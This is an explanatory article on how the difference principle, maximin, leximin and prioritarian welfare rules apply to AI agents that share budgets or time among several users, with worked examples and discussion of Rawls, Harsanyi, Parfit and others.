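# The difference principle and prioritarian weighting in AI agents that serve several users

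## How an AI agent comes to choose between its users

The difference principle and prioritarianism are ideas from moral philosophy about how much weight to give badly off people when a choice affects many. The difference principle, proposed by the American philosopher John Rawls, holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Philosophers developed both largely with whole societies in mind. The ideas now have a smaller, more literal application in software that acts for several people at once and cannot give all of them what they want.

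An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, sending messages, booking rooms or running code. In most current agents, a program calls a language model repeatedly, each time giving it the result of the last step. A user is a person the agent acts for and whose interests its choices affect. When an agent has more than one user, almost any limit on money, time or attention forces it to put somebody first, whether or not its designers thought about who that should be.

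### Shared agents and shared resources

Companies already sell agents that a whole team uses. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares. Two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the office messaging program Slack. All employees deal with a single Claude "identity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026), and can hand half-finished tasks to one another. Anyone in a channel (a group conversation) can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, even if someone else started the task.

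Users may also share a budget. According to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, tasks in channels draw on a balance that the organisation funds, up to a spending limit for each billing period. Users' interests can then conflict even if nobody quarrels, because a long data analysis for one colleague can use up money that would have paid for another's bug fix. A household robot faces the same problem with its time when it has one free hour and two residents want help. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses another example, an assistant that arranges meetings. If more than one hour is possible, the hour the assistant proposes will suit some people better than others.

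The software often has no way to represent several users separately. The chat interfaces that Yang and colleagues examined have a single "user" role, so messages from several people reach the model as labelled passages inside what looks like one person's turn.

In the other arrangement, each person has their own agent, and the agents have to coordinate over something their users share. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives several examples: three relatives' agents planning one holiday (camping or a boutique hotel), residents' smart-home agents disagreeing about the heating, and rival teams' agents competing for time on a computing cluster. In each case, no single person has authority over all the agents. The paper proposes a protocol, a common set of message types, that has agents announce what they intend to do before doing it and lets them refer disputes to an agreed arbiter. The protocol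 establishes who may decide a dispute, but not how the arbiter should weigh one user against another.

Agents without an arbiter may share resources badly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 evaluation in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Today's models are far more capable than the ones GovSim tested. The result is also little evidence of which users would suffer most, because everyone loses when a shared resource runs out.

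When a resource does have a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper must choose between users much as a shared agent does. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the servers that run language models, where many people's agents delay one another and a scheduler decides who waits. They measure how badly an agent fares by its slowdown, which is the time its work takes under sharing (queuing included) divided by the time it would take alone. A job that needs ten minutes alone and takes thirty has a slowdown of 3. They then correct for how busy the machines are. If three jobs share one machine equally throughout, each should take three times as long, so a slowdown of 3 becomes a corrected figure of 1. Their scheduler, Duru, gives precedence to agents that have fallen behind their equal share. It cut the corrected slowdown at the 99th percentile, the level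 that only the worst-treated hundredth of agents exceed, by 44.4% on average. Total output ranged from about 92% to 127% of a leading rival system's, so helping the worst-off agents reduced total output in some set-ups but not in others.

In this second arrangement, a rule that favours the worst off seems to belong in the scheduler or arbiter, not in each agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that, for example, dispute a phone bill for a customer. The person on the other end may have interests directly opposed to the customer's, and may flatter the agent or press it for concessions. That person is not a user, so an agent that compromised out of concern for both would fail its only user.

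### Welfare numbers, welfare functions and policies

To compare its options, an agent needs some account of how each user fares under each one. A welfare number represents how well off a user is under an option. Economists who assess public policy also use such numbers. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, discuss measures that turn each outcome into a list of well-being numbers that are comparable between people. Comparability is the demanding part, because if A has 30 and B has 45, A must actually be worse off than B, not just more likely to complain.

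Someone also has to specify what the welfare number measures. Slowdown can serve as a very narrow measure of welfare, with the advantage that a machine can calculate it. In checks against real measurements, Lee and colleagues' estimates of how long work would have taken alone were off by less than 2% on average. But by this measure, a threefold delay to a hobby project is as bad as one to a hospital's staff rota. To tell which colleague a delay hurts more, a team assistant would need information that is much harder to observe.

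A welfare function is a rule that combines all the users' welfare numbers into one score, so that the option with the highest score ranks first. Yang and colleagues, for instance, use a sum in which each user's utility carries a priority weight that somebody sets from outside. A policy is the agent's complete rule for what to do in each situation. A designer may write down a welfare function and build an agent to maximise it, but an agent's policy can also regularly favour some users over others when nobody has written a welfare function.

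Language models tend towards the latter condition because of how developers train them. Developers collect people's choices between answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. As Yang and colleagues point out, this typically reduces preferences to a single reward. It leaves the model with no explicit representation of who wanted what, or of what one person lost when another gained.

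### Three users and three options

Suppose that A, B and C share a team assistant whose budget for the month will not cover everything they have asked for. It can put the whole budget into B's and C's large projects and leave A's work nearly untouched (option 1). It can do A's most urgent work first and give B and C the rest (option 2). Or it can divide its effort so that all three end up nearly level, at the price of finishing nobody's project (option 3). The welfare numbers, taken for the moment as known and comparable, are these:

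| | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 150 | 10 | 19.85 |
| Option 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 135 | 30 | 19.93 |
| Option 3 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 102 | 32 | 17.49 |

Write $w_i(x)$ for the welfare number of user $i$ under option $x$. The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest sum of welfare numbers:

$$\sum_i w_i(x)$$

A utilitarian agent picks option 1, which has a total of 150. Utilitarians believe, as the philosopher Derek Parfit puts it, that "we should always aim for the greatest sum of benefits", no matter who receives them. A's 10 points therefore count only as part of the total.

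Maximin chooses the option in which the worst-off user is as well off as possible, which means the largest value of

$$\min_i w_i(x)$$

Under maximin, the agent picks option 3 because the worst-off user gets 32, compared with 30 under option 2 and 10 under option 1. The evenness of option 3 doesn't affect the choice. If option 3 gave every user exactly 29, the agent would pick option 2. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off users.

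A prioritarian rule first transforms each welfare number so that equal gains count for more at lower levels, and then adds up the results:

$$\sum_i g(w_i(x))$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* adopts a definition in which the function $g$ must be strictly increasing and strictly concave. This means that a gain to any user always raises the score, but each further point for that user raises it by less than the one before. If $g$ is the square root, for example, raising a user from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the score, and raising the same user from 25 to 100 adds only 5 more. With square roots, the rule picks option 2.

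In the move from option 1 to option 2, A gains 20 points while B loses 15 and C loses 20, so the utilitarian sum falls by 15. In square roots, A's gain is 2.31 and the two losses total 2.24, so the prioritarian rule slightly favors the move. In the move from option 2 to option 3, A gains 2 points, or 0.18 in square roots, while B and C lose 35 between them, or 2.62. The prioritarian rule rejects this move, but maximin favors it and would do so however much B and C lost, as long as both stayed above 30. The prioritarian rule lets gains and losses offset one another, but gives a point more weight when the user is worse off. How much more depends on the choice of $g$, which a single number, the priority parameter, can control.

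The example also shows roughly how exact the numbers need to be. If A's welfare under option 1 were 11 instead of 10, the sum of square roots for option 1 would rise to 20.01 and the prioritarian choice would switch to option 1. If A's welfare under option 2 were 33 instead of 30, maximin would switch to option 2. The utilitarian choice is less sensitive to small changes here because option 1 leads by 15 points, but in another case the sums could be close and the minimums far apart.

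### Why maximin is not the difference principle

Writers often call maximin the "Rawlsian" rule because it resembles Rawls's difference principle, but that principle has a different purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), it applies primarily to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its major political, economic and social institutions. It compares representative members of social groups, for instance the typical unskilled worker and the typical entrepreneur, by what they can expect over their lives of certain all-purpose goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities. It operates only within a framework that already secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

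According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls wanted legislators to use the difference principle when they design the economy. Judges, administrators and ordinary citizens then apply the resulting laws and rules to particular cases. An agent that divides a month's budget among three colleagues looks far more like an administrator than a legislator.

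Rawls uses the term "allocative justice" for problems like the agent's, where somebody must divide a given stock of goods among particular people whose desires and needs are known. He denies that this is the main problem of distributive justice. In such cases he finds it natural to go by desires and needs, "or even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction", which in the example would mean option 1. But he adds the condition that the people concerned did not produce the goods and do not already cooperate with one another. Colleagues do cooperate, and may well have earned the budget together. The shared assistant's situation therefore falls somewhere between the two cases Rawls describes, and his text alone does not settle which rule the assistant should follow.

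The word "maximin" can confuse readers because it also names a rule for one person choosing under uncertainty. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* states that rule separately, as valuing each prospect by its worst possible final outcome. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that the criterion for fairness between people and the rule for uncertainty are "two very different things". A person can be cautious about their own risks and still be indifferent to the poor. Maximin as defined above applies across users, and anyone may adopt it for any choice that affects several people without accepting Rawls's theory of institutions.

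The worst off are also harder for an agent to identify. Rawls's account requires finding the least advantaged group, but not knowing how much worse off it is than the others, and income statistics help a great deal in finding it. An agent has to work out which of three particular people is worst off this week, perhaps from little more than what they have typed.

### Which evidence bears on which question

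Whether an agent ought to give priority to A is a philosophical question that no experiment can answer. Philosophers can examine whether being worst off strengthens a person's claim and whether the reasons Rawls gave for institutions also apply to software. Formal theorists take the rules as given and work out what they imply, such as which formulas rank options consistently and what happens to a rule when outcomes are uncertain or the same users return every day. Measurement theorists study where welfare numbers could come from and which comparisons between people those numbers can support.

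In a simulation, researchers set the welfare numbers themselves, so they can test whether an algorithm finds the option that a rule favours and how much total welfare is lost by choosing it. They don't have to estimate anyone's welfare, which is the hard part of the problem with real people. Training experiments test whether a language model can learn from groups who disagree without simply learning to please the largest one.

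Experiments with human participants show which rule people choose for an assistant, and perhaps whether they would accept one that sometimes ranked them last. This is evidence of what people accept, but a majority can be mistaken about what is fair. Tests of language models show how existing models handle conflicting claims when nobody has given them a welfare function. Services in use provide evidence of what operators have decided to do when users compete for the same budget or machine, including when they serve users on a first come, first served basis.

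## Philosophical arguments for and against putting the worst-off first

### Agreeing on rules without knowing one's place

Rawls's main argument for the difference principle starts from an imagined agreement, which he calls the original position. The future members of a society must agree on principles for its main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their class, talents or intelligence, what they will want out of life, or whether they are unusually averse to risk. Each tries to do as well as possible and is indifferent to how the others fare. Since nobody can rig a principle in their own favour, Rawls holds that whatever they would agree on is fair. Critics object that a contract nobody signed can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that the exercise imposes no new obligations and only works out what people's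 existing convictions about fairness commit them to.

The parties would start from equal shares, because nobody could expect more and nobody would have a reason to take less. Rawls assumes that they feel no envy, so they would not object to inequalities that leave everyone better off, such as higher pay that draws people into long training. But whoever gains least from an inequality holds a kind of veto over it, which leads Rawls to the difference principle.

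Someone with a veto might still trade it for a chance of being rich. Rawls explains why the parties wouldn't by using the maximin rule for uncertainty, the cautious rule for one person's own gambles. He illustrates it with three decisions under three possible circumstances, with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The last column shows the average if the circumstances are equally likely, an assumption that isn't part of the rule.

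| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.33 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.33 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.33 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which brings in at least $500, while the other two could lose $700 or $800. Decision 3 also has the highest average here. But maximin would still select it if circumstance 3 were almost certain, even though the expected gain from decision 2 would then be nearly $600 higher.

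Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor guide. He thinks it becomes reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would risk outcomes "that one can hardly accept" by choosing otherwise. In his view, the original position has all three features to a high degree. The veil of ignorance removes any basis for estimating likelihoods; his own principles, which put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains, guarantee a satisfactory minimum; and a utilitarian society might, under some conditions, permit serious violations of liberty. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing maximin*, argues that these reasons still fail to show that maximin is the uniquely rational way to choose in the original position.

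### Would three colleagues choose maximin?

Suppose that A, B and C, the three colleagues with the shared assistant, had to pick its rule before they knew who would have the small urgent job and who the large projects. They could still estimate their chances, because there are three positions for three people and they could learn from the assistant's logs how often it leaves each kind of request unfinished. Fairness seems to require only that none of them know which position will be theirs, not that the logs be hidden from them. The agent may well be unsure how well off its users are, but uncertainty about welfare gives nobody a reason to choose as if they were bound to come last.

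The guaranteed minimum isn't very satisfactory either. Maximin secures a welfare number of 32 by dividing the assistant's effort so evenly that nobody finishes a project. Colleagues would care little about anything better only if they were fairly content with an unfinished project. The condition of a satisfactory minimum fits some other agents well. If a household robot brings residents their medication and also tidies up, the medication is a natural minimum and the tidying is a convenience.

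The worst outcome for A is a bad month, which is not intolerable, because A can complain, go to a manager or do the work by hand. A resident who cannot get out of bed without the robot has no such alternative. Somebody behind the veil could hardly accept a rule that might leave this person in bed all day for the sake of other people's errands. Rawls's conditions therefore give some support to maximin for agents that people depend on for essentials, but they support at most a guaranteed minimum for an ordinary office assistant.

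An assistant also makes many decisions, which further weakens the case for caution. Rawls discusses the economist Francis Edgeworth's argument that self-interested people would accept utilitarian policies because each of them would probably benefit overall from a long run of decisions. He replies that this requires many small, independent decisions and people who move between social positions more or less at random. Society doesn't meet these conditions, since removing a tariff on imported food, for example, can permanently change how landowners stand relative to industrial workers. But he allows that the argument might give the utilitarian principle a subordinate place in "lesser questions of policy". An assistant that handles forty small requests a week comes much closer to Edgeworth's assumptions, provided that the colleagues take turns at being the hardest to help. If A's work always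 yields few points per hour, A loses every time and the losses don't average out.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi had used a version of the original position before Rawls did, and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, asks each person to choose as though they had the same chance, $1/n$, of turning out to be any of the $n$ people affected. A rational chooser then picks the option with the highest expected utility:

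$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, w_i(x)$$

This is the average welfare. For the three colleagues the averages are 50, 45 and 34, so choosing by the average would have the assistant put the whole budget into B's and C's projects. While the number of users stays fixed, the average and the sum always rank options in the same order.

Harsanyi argues against maximin with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must turn it down, however good it is. The same person could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi objects that maximin lets the worst possible outcome settle the choice no matter how unlikely that outcome is.

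This objection to Rawls is weaker than it looks. The job-seeker knows roughly how likely a crash is and cares a great deal about the better job, so two of Rawls's three conditions for using the maximin rule fail, and Rawls had already said that the rule does not suit most choices. In his 1974 article, he also tries to justify maximin as a standard of fairness without relying on it as a rule for choice under uncertainty. The example does show that he needs to explain why people in the original position should ignore probabilities. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that much of the discussion of his argument has been about whether he can.

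One of Rawls's objections is that the equal chances rest only on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. He thinks a choice this important, which people would have to defend to their descendants, needs a firmer basis. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid probabilities. Someone who freely chooses between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses reveals whether they put the chance of winning above or below a half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin in the original position behaves as if they were nearly certain to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi sees no possible justification for that.

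Harsanyi adds that one can also read $1/n$ without reference to chance, as the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight to begin with. This reading suits a shared agent, since its designer can give all users equal weight without imagining a lottery. But it is not enough to establish the utilitarian rule, because maximin and prioritarian rules treat users equally in the same sense. Under those rules too, exchanging A's and B's welfare numbers leaves an option's score unchanged.

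Rawls's other explanation is that each $w_i$ in the equal-chance calculation reflects a different person's aims, whereas people weighing their own prospects judge every outcome by one set of aims. He doubts that an average of the $w_i$ means anything to the person choosing. Harsanyi replies that the same basic psychological laws govern everybody's preferences, so anyone with B's biology and life history would have B's preferences. Comparing two people then amounts to comparing two lives that one person might have had. He admits that such comparisons are often wrong in practice, but points out that people make them whenever they decide which friend needs their time more. The utilitarian and prioritarian rules both require these comparisons of gains and losses, while maximin requires only knowing who is worse off than whom. Harsanyi himself counts this as a practical advantage of maximin in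 applications such as setting income tax.

The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. The utilities in Harsanyi's formula come from people's choices between gambles, so they already reflect how much people dislike risk. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) says that Rawls's argument does not do justice to this fact, and describes concern with the worst possible outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion. Rawls grants that the more risk-averse people are, the more closely average utility will resemble the difference principle, at least for economic benefits. Much therefore depends on what the welfare numbers measure. If they measure hours of the assistant's time, a cautious person behind the veil will value the fiftieth hour much less than the fifth, and will lean towards helping A. If they are utilities in Harsanyi's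 sense, they already reflect that caution.

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on prioritarianism. She accepts that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone, but argues that this person should give extra weight to the possibility of doing badly. The resulting rule counts everyone and gives the most weight to whoever is worst off.

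Harsanyi gives another example, which doesn't depend on the veil of ignorance. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would gain several months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the drug should go to the patient with cancer, who is clearly worse off, whereas under both utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the otherwise healthy patient.

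Harsanyi's example is less clear than he makes it. Maximin compares how people end up, and whichever patient goes without the drug will die. If welfare means remaining years of life, the lowest number is close to zero either way. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, and leximin favours the otherwise healthy patient, who would live for decades if treated. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if dying now with cancer is worse than dying now without it, or if priority goes to whoever is worse off before treatment. The designer of an agent has to settle the same point, because "help whoever is doing worst at the moment" and "choose the option whose worst-off user does best" can send the budget to different people.

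### Parfit and the two children

Derek Parfit's 1991 Lindley Lecture made prioritarianism prominent among philosophers. It begins from a case that Thomas Nagel had described. A parent with two children can move to the city, where the second child can get treatment for a serious health problem, or to a suburb, where the healthy first child would flourish. Parfit gave the case these numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

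| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, and Parfit asked whether someone could choose it without caring about equality at all. Someone who held what he called the Priority View, now known as prioritarianism, could do so, because on that view what matters is how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

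But prioritarians don't have to choose the city. The second child gains one point there and the first child loses five, so the city wins only if points for the second child count for much more. Adding the square roots of the children's welfare numbers gives the city 7.63 and the suburb 8, so the suburb wins. Another concave rule, which scores each child as minus one divided by their welfare number, gives the city −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so the city narrowly wins. We therefore can't tell what a prioritarian agent will do in a case like this until somebody specifies how much priority it gives to the worse-off.

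Parfit separated priority from equality because of what he called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Suppose the assistant slowed down B's and C's projects until their welfare numbers, like A's, were 10. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself can say that the loss to B and C makes this much worse overall, but must still accept that the change was good in one respect. Many people find that absurd, although some egalitarians readily accept it.

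On the Priority View, nothing about the slowdown is good, since two people lose and no one gains. Maximin handles this case rather badly because it scores the original and levelled-down options equally. The lowest number is 10 in both, so an agent following maximin alone would have no reason to avoid sabotaging B and C. Leximin gives the agent a reason, since the second-worst-off user is better off without the sabotage. An agent that tries to shrink the gap between its best-served and worst-served users has an incentive to level down, because serving B and C badly is often the easiest way to shrink that gap.

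The difference between valuing equality and valuing priority may not show up in an agent's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can rewrite any prioritarian ranking as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality and get exactly the same order. A designer can test the penalty with a case of levelling down, in which better-off users are made worse off and no one benefits. If the penalty makes the agent prefer that outcome, the agent is no longer prioritarian.

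### When a small benefit outweighs any number of large ones

Maximin and leximin put the worst-off person first without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the example of Darsh, who has tension headaches as well as a serious chronic illness that everyone in some group also has. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure the whole group of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh should get the pill, even if the group had thousands of members.

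Prioritarians can avoid this result because they add up everyone's weighted well-being. If worse headaches would take Darsh from 20 to 19, and a cure would take each of the others from 21 to 41, then under a square-root weighting Darsh would lose 0.11 and each of the others would gain 1.82. Curing even one of them therefore counts about sixteen times as much as sparing Darsh the worse headaches. A point for Darsh counts only slightly more than a point for anyone else, because he is only slightly worse off. The same issue arises for an agent whose users all do well. If A is at 90 and C is at 99, maximin still puts the smallest benefit to A ahead of any benefit to C, while the square-root rule values a further point for A about 5% more than one for C.

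Adding up weighted benefits can also let many small gains to well-off people outweigh a severe loss to someone badly off. Suppose an agent could give each of several hundred people at level 80 a benefit of 0.1, but only by letting one person fall from 20 to 1. Under the square-root rule, 622 such people are enough to justify it. A stronger concave function would raise the number, but an agent may have a great many users. One response is to set a threshold and give absolute priority only to people below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Darsh's problem then returns at the threshold, since a trivial loss to somebody just below it would outweigh any gains to people just above. This is a real defect, though perhaps a smaller one in a service where the threshold marks something definite, such as whether a resident has had their medication.

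Rawls acknowledges the objection that, under absolute priority, it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices don't come up. In a society with equal liberties, open careers and competitive markets, he argues, the gains of the better-off pay for training and organisation that also benefit the worst-off, so the two groups' prospects tend to move together. Arrow finds this plainly false, and gives the example of a government that cuts both welfare payments and the top rate of income tax. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian rule would recommend the same policies.

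Rawls's answer does not help a shared assistant, whatever its merits for a whole economy. Nothing ensures that budget spent on C eventually benefits A. The assistant already faces a choice of roughly the kind he thought impossible, in which the worst-off colleague gains 2 points and the other two lose a combined 35.

### Does the difference principle apply to an AI agent?

In his 1974 article, Rawls replied to the example of the two patients by saying that maximin is not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." An assistant that divides a month's budget among three colleagues is also in a small-scale situation. A designer who cites Rawls in support of maximin therefore can't use this reply to dismiss the counterexamples, because it would also rule out maximin for the assistant.

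Harsanyi, who quotes the passage in a postscript, calls the defence "singularly inept". He says his examples have nothing to do with scale, since the same question arises for a national health system that must give scarce staff either to the patients who would benefit most or to those with the least hope, a choice that would affect several hundred thousand people. He also asks at what number of people the basic principles of morality are supposed to change.

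There probably is no such number, but Rawls has a better basis for the distinction than size. *A Theory of Justice* singles out the basic structure of society because its effects on people's lives are profound and begin at birth, before anyone has chosen or deserved anything. Rawls says principles that suit this structure may not work for private associations or voluntary arrangements, although he hopes a modified theory could help with those later. On this reading, the principle does not cover the doctor's ward, but it may well cover a national health system. Harsanyi's enlarged example therefore still needs an answer.

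In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that some AI systems now belong to what Rawls calls the basic structure. He argues that major institutions consist of people and technology acting on each other, and that AI already helps to decide who gets parole, welfare support, public housing, loans and job opportunities. He takes two tests from Rawls. The first is whether a practice profoundly and pervasively affects people's life chances. The second concerns "background justice", the conditions that stop many individually fair transactions from adding up to an inequality so large that some people can no longer refuse what the rich and powerful offer them. Gabriel thinks that systems which decide on credit or welfare meet both tests.

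Gabriel concludes that AI systems in core institutions should make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could, rather than just leave them no worse off than before. He adds that taxing those who gain afterwards does not fully make up for a bad design, partly because money cannot restore lost self-respect. He is more cautious about other systems. Search and recommendation systems probably affect people deeply enough, but it is less clear that they matter for background justice, and he calls the attempt to extend the principle to a wider set of systems "somewhat inconclusive".

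By these tests the team assistant is outside the basic structure. An agent through which most people in a country applied for benefits or found work would plausibly be inside it. Even then, the difference principle would not require the agent to apply maximin to each decision because, as Arrow observes, Rawls's principles are for choosing institutions, not for making individual allocations. The principle would apply to the design of the whole service, and the least advantaged people in society might not be among the agent's users. If a benefits agent helps A, B and C, all three may be comfortably off compared with people who have never managed to open an account.

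A designer can adopt maximin or a prioritarian rule for a small agent without claiming that Rawls requires it. Rawls argues that nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss just because others gain more from it, and this argument isn't obviously limited to the basic structure. Parfit's view never had that limit, and its first example was a single family deciding where to live. The case for a small agent giving priority to its worst-off users has to rest on reasons like these, and on whether the users' gains and losses are serious enough for the reasons to apply.

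### What the users are already owed

All of the rules so far use only welfare numbers, but users often have other kinds of claims. Suppose that C's department pays four fifths of the assistant's budget, B is on call this week and must handle any failure of the company's website, and a manager has promised A the whole of Friday. The welfare numbers include none of this, and an agent that ignored it would wrong somebody whichever option it chose.

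Robert Nozick pressed a general version of this objection. He held that people's property rights do not depend on social cooperation, and that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. People in the original position choose principles by considering how everyone will fare, so Nozick thought they could never arrive at one based on who made or was promised what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that the difference principle regulates a fair process rather than prescribing a pattern of holdings, and that people are entitled to whatever they get by actually going through that process.

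When applied to an agent, this reply concedes most of what the objector wants. Rawls thinks entitlements very often come from institutions and the legitimate expectations they create, and his principles for individuals include a duty to keep promises. A Rawlsian assistant would give A the promised Friday, even if B was worse off that day. If A complained in other weeks that the rules always favour whoever pays, that complaint would go to the people who wrote the rules.

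Philosophers dispute claims based on payment more than any others. Arrow reports that his economics students found it self-evident that people are entitled to what they produce, and that he had considerable difficulty persuading them otherwise. Rawls treats even natural talent as a common asset whose benefits everybody should share. Arrow agrees with that judgement but notes that Rawls hardly argues for it. Someone who shares it may think that C contributes more largely because C is lucky enough to work for a rich department. That might be a good reason for the company to fund the assistant differently, but it is a much weaker reason for the assistant to spend C's money on A without saying so.

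A claim based on someone's role is often a claim about the welfare of people other than the users. During an outage, B needs precedence because thousands of customers are waiting, but the assistant's calculation leaves out their welfare. Including it would restore B's precedence without a special rule for people on call.

These objections apply to the utilitarian rule as much as to maximin. Harsanyi denies that giving resources to whoever benefits most uses the loser as a mere means, but he assumes that the loser has "no prior property rights" over those resources. If C has paid for the hours, that assumption is false, and giving C's hours to B because B would gain more needs as much justification as giving them to A because A is worst off.

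An agent can respect such claims by honouring contracts, promises and duties first and applying a welfare function only to what remains. Almost everything remains if the users share a common fund that nobody has reserved, but almost nothing does if each has bought a fixed number of hours, unless they agree to pool them. Users could also agree on the weighting in advance, before they know who will have a bad month. That would be an actual agreement under something like a veil of ignorance, and whoever ended up worst off would have consented to the rule. The agreement would carry less authority if A had been too junior to refuse.

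## Formulas for giving priority to the worse off

If A, B and C agreed in advance to favour whoever was worst off, they would still have to choose a formula, and infinitely many formulas favour the worse off to some degree. Economists and philosophers narrow the choice by stating conditions that a reasonable ranking of options should meet and proving which formulas meet them.

### Conditions on a ranking

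The conditions are easiest to see when each option is a list of welfare numbers in the order A, B, C. Option 1, for example, is (10, 60, 80).

Under the Pareto condition, an option is better than another if at least one user is better off and nobody is worse off, so (10, 60, 81) beats (10, 60, 80). Under anonymity, which user has which number does not matter, so (10, 60, 80) and (80, 10, 60) are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a ranking "welfarist" if it meets these two conditions and also treats two options as equally good whenever each user is as well off under one as under the other.

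Three further conditions separate the welfarist rules from one another. Under the Pigou–Dalton condition, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving welfare from a better-off user to a worse-off one is an improvement if the gap between them shrinks, no welfare is lost and nobody else is affected. For example, moving 10 points from B to A turns (10, 60, 80) into (20, 50, 80), which must be better. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both lists add up to 150.

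Separability means that users unaffected by a choice have no influence on the ranking. If (30, 40, 80) is better than (10, 65, 80), then (30, 40, 5) must be better than (10, 65, 5), because C is equally well off under both options in each pair. Continuity rules out sudden reversals. If (30, 45, 60) is better than (10, 60, 80), it must stay better when every number in it falls by a small enough amount.

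The encyclopedia compares several rules on these conditions. The row for plain maximin follows from that rule's definition.

| Rule | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
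| Plain maximin | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Maximin, leximin and the generalised Gini

Plain maximin fails the Pareto condition because it can ignore a gain that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose the assistant has carried out option 3 and finds a spare hour that would raise C from 36 to 60. The lowest number is 32 in both (32, 34, 36) and (32, 34, 60), so maximin gives the assistant no reason to use the hour. Leximin sorts each list from lowest to highest and compares the lists entry by entry until two entries differ. Here the first two entries tie and the third is higher if the assistant helps C, so leximin favours helping.

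This repair makes leximin extremely sensitive to small differences. It ranks (30, 45, 60) above (30, 40, 90), because A gets 30 in both and B gets 45 rather than 40. If A's number in the first list were 29.99, leximin would rank the second list higher. An error of a hundredth of a point in estimating A's welfare could therefore change the outcome for everyone. Another drawback, which Adler and Norheim point out in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, is that no numerical score can represent leximin. That makes it awkward for an agent that chooses by maximising a number, especially one that has to average over uncertain results.

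Pigou–Dalton covers only transfers in which the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the much stronger condition behind maximin, that a sufficiently small transfer to a worse-off user is an improvement however inefficient it is. Anyone who thinks the assistant should sometimes refuse to take fifty points from C to give A one point rejects that condition.

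A generalised Gini rule weights users by rank. With three users and weights of 3, 2 and 1, it multiplies the lowest welfare number by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. Option 1 scores 230, option 2 scores 240 and option 3 scores 200, so the assistant picks option 2. Lara Buchak derives a rule of this kind from cautious choice behind the veil of ignorance.

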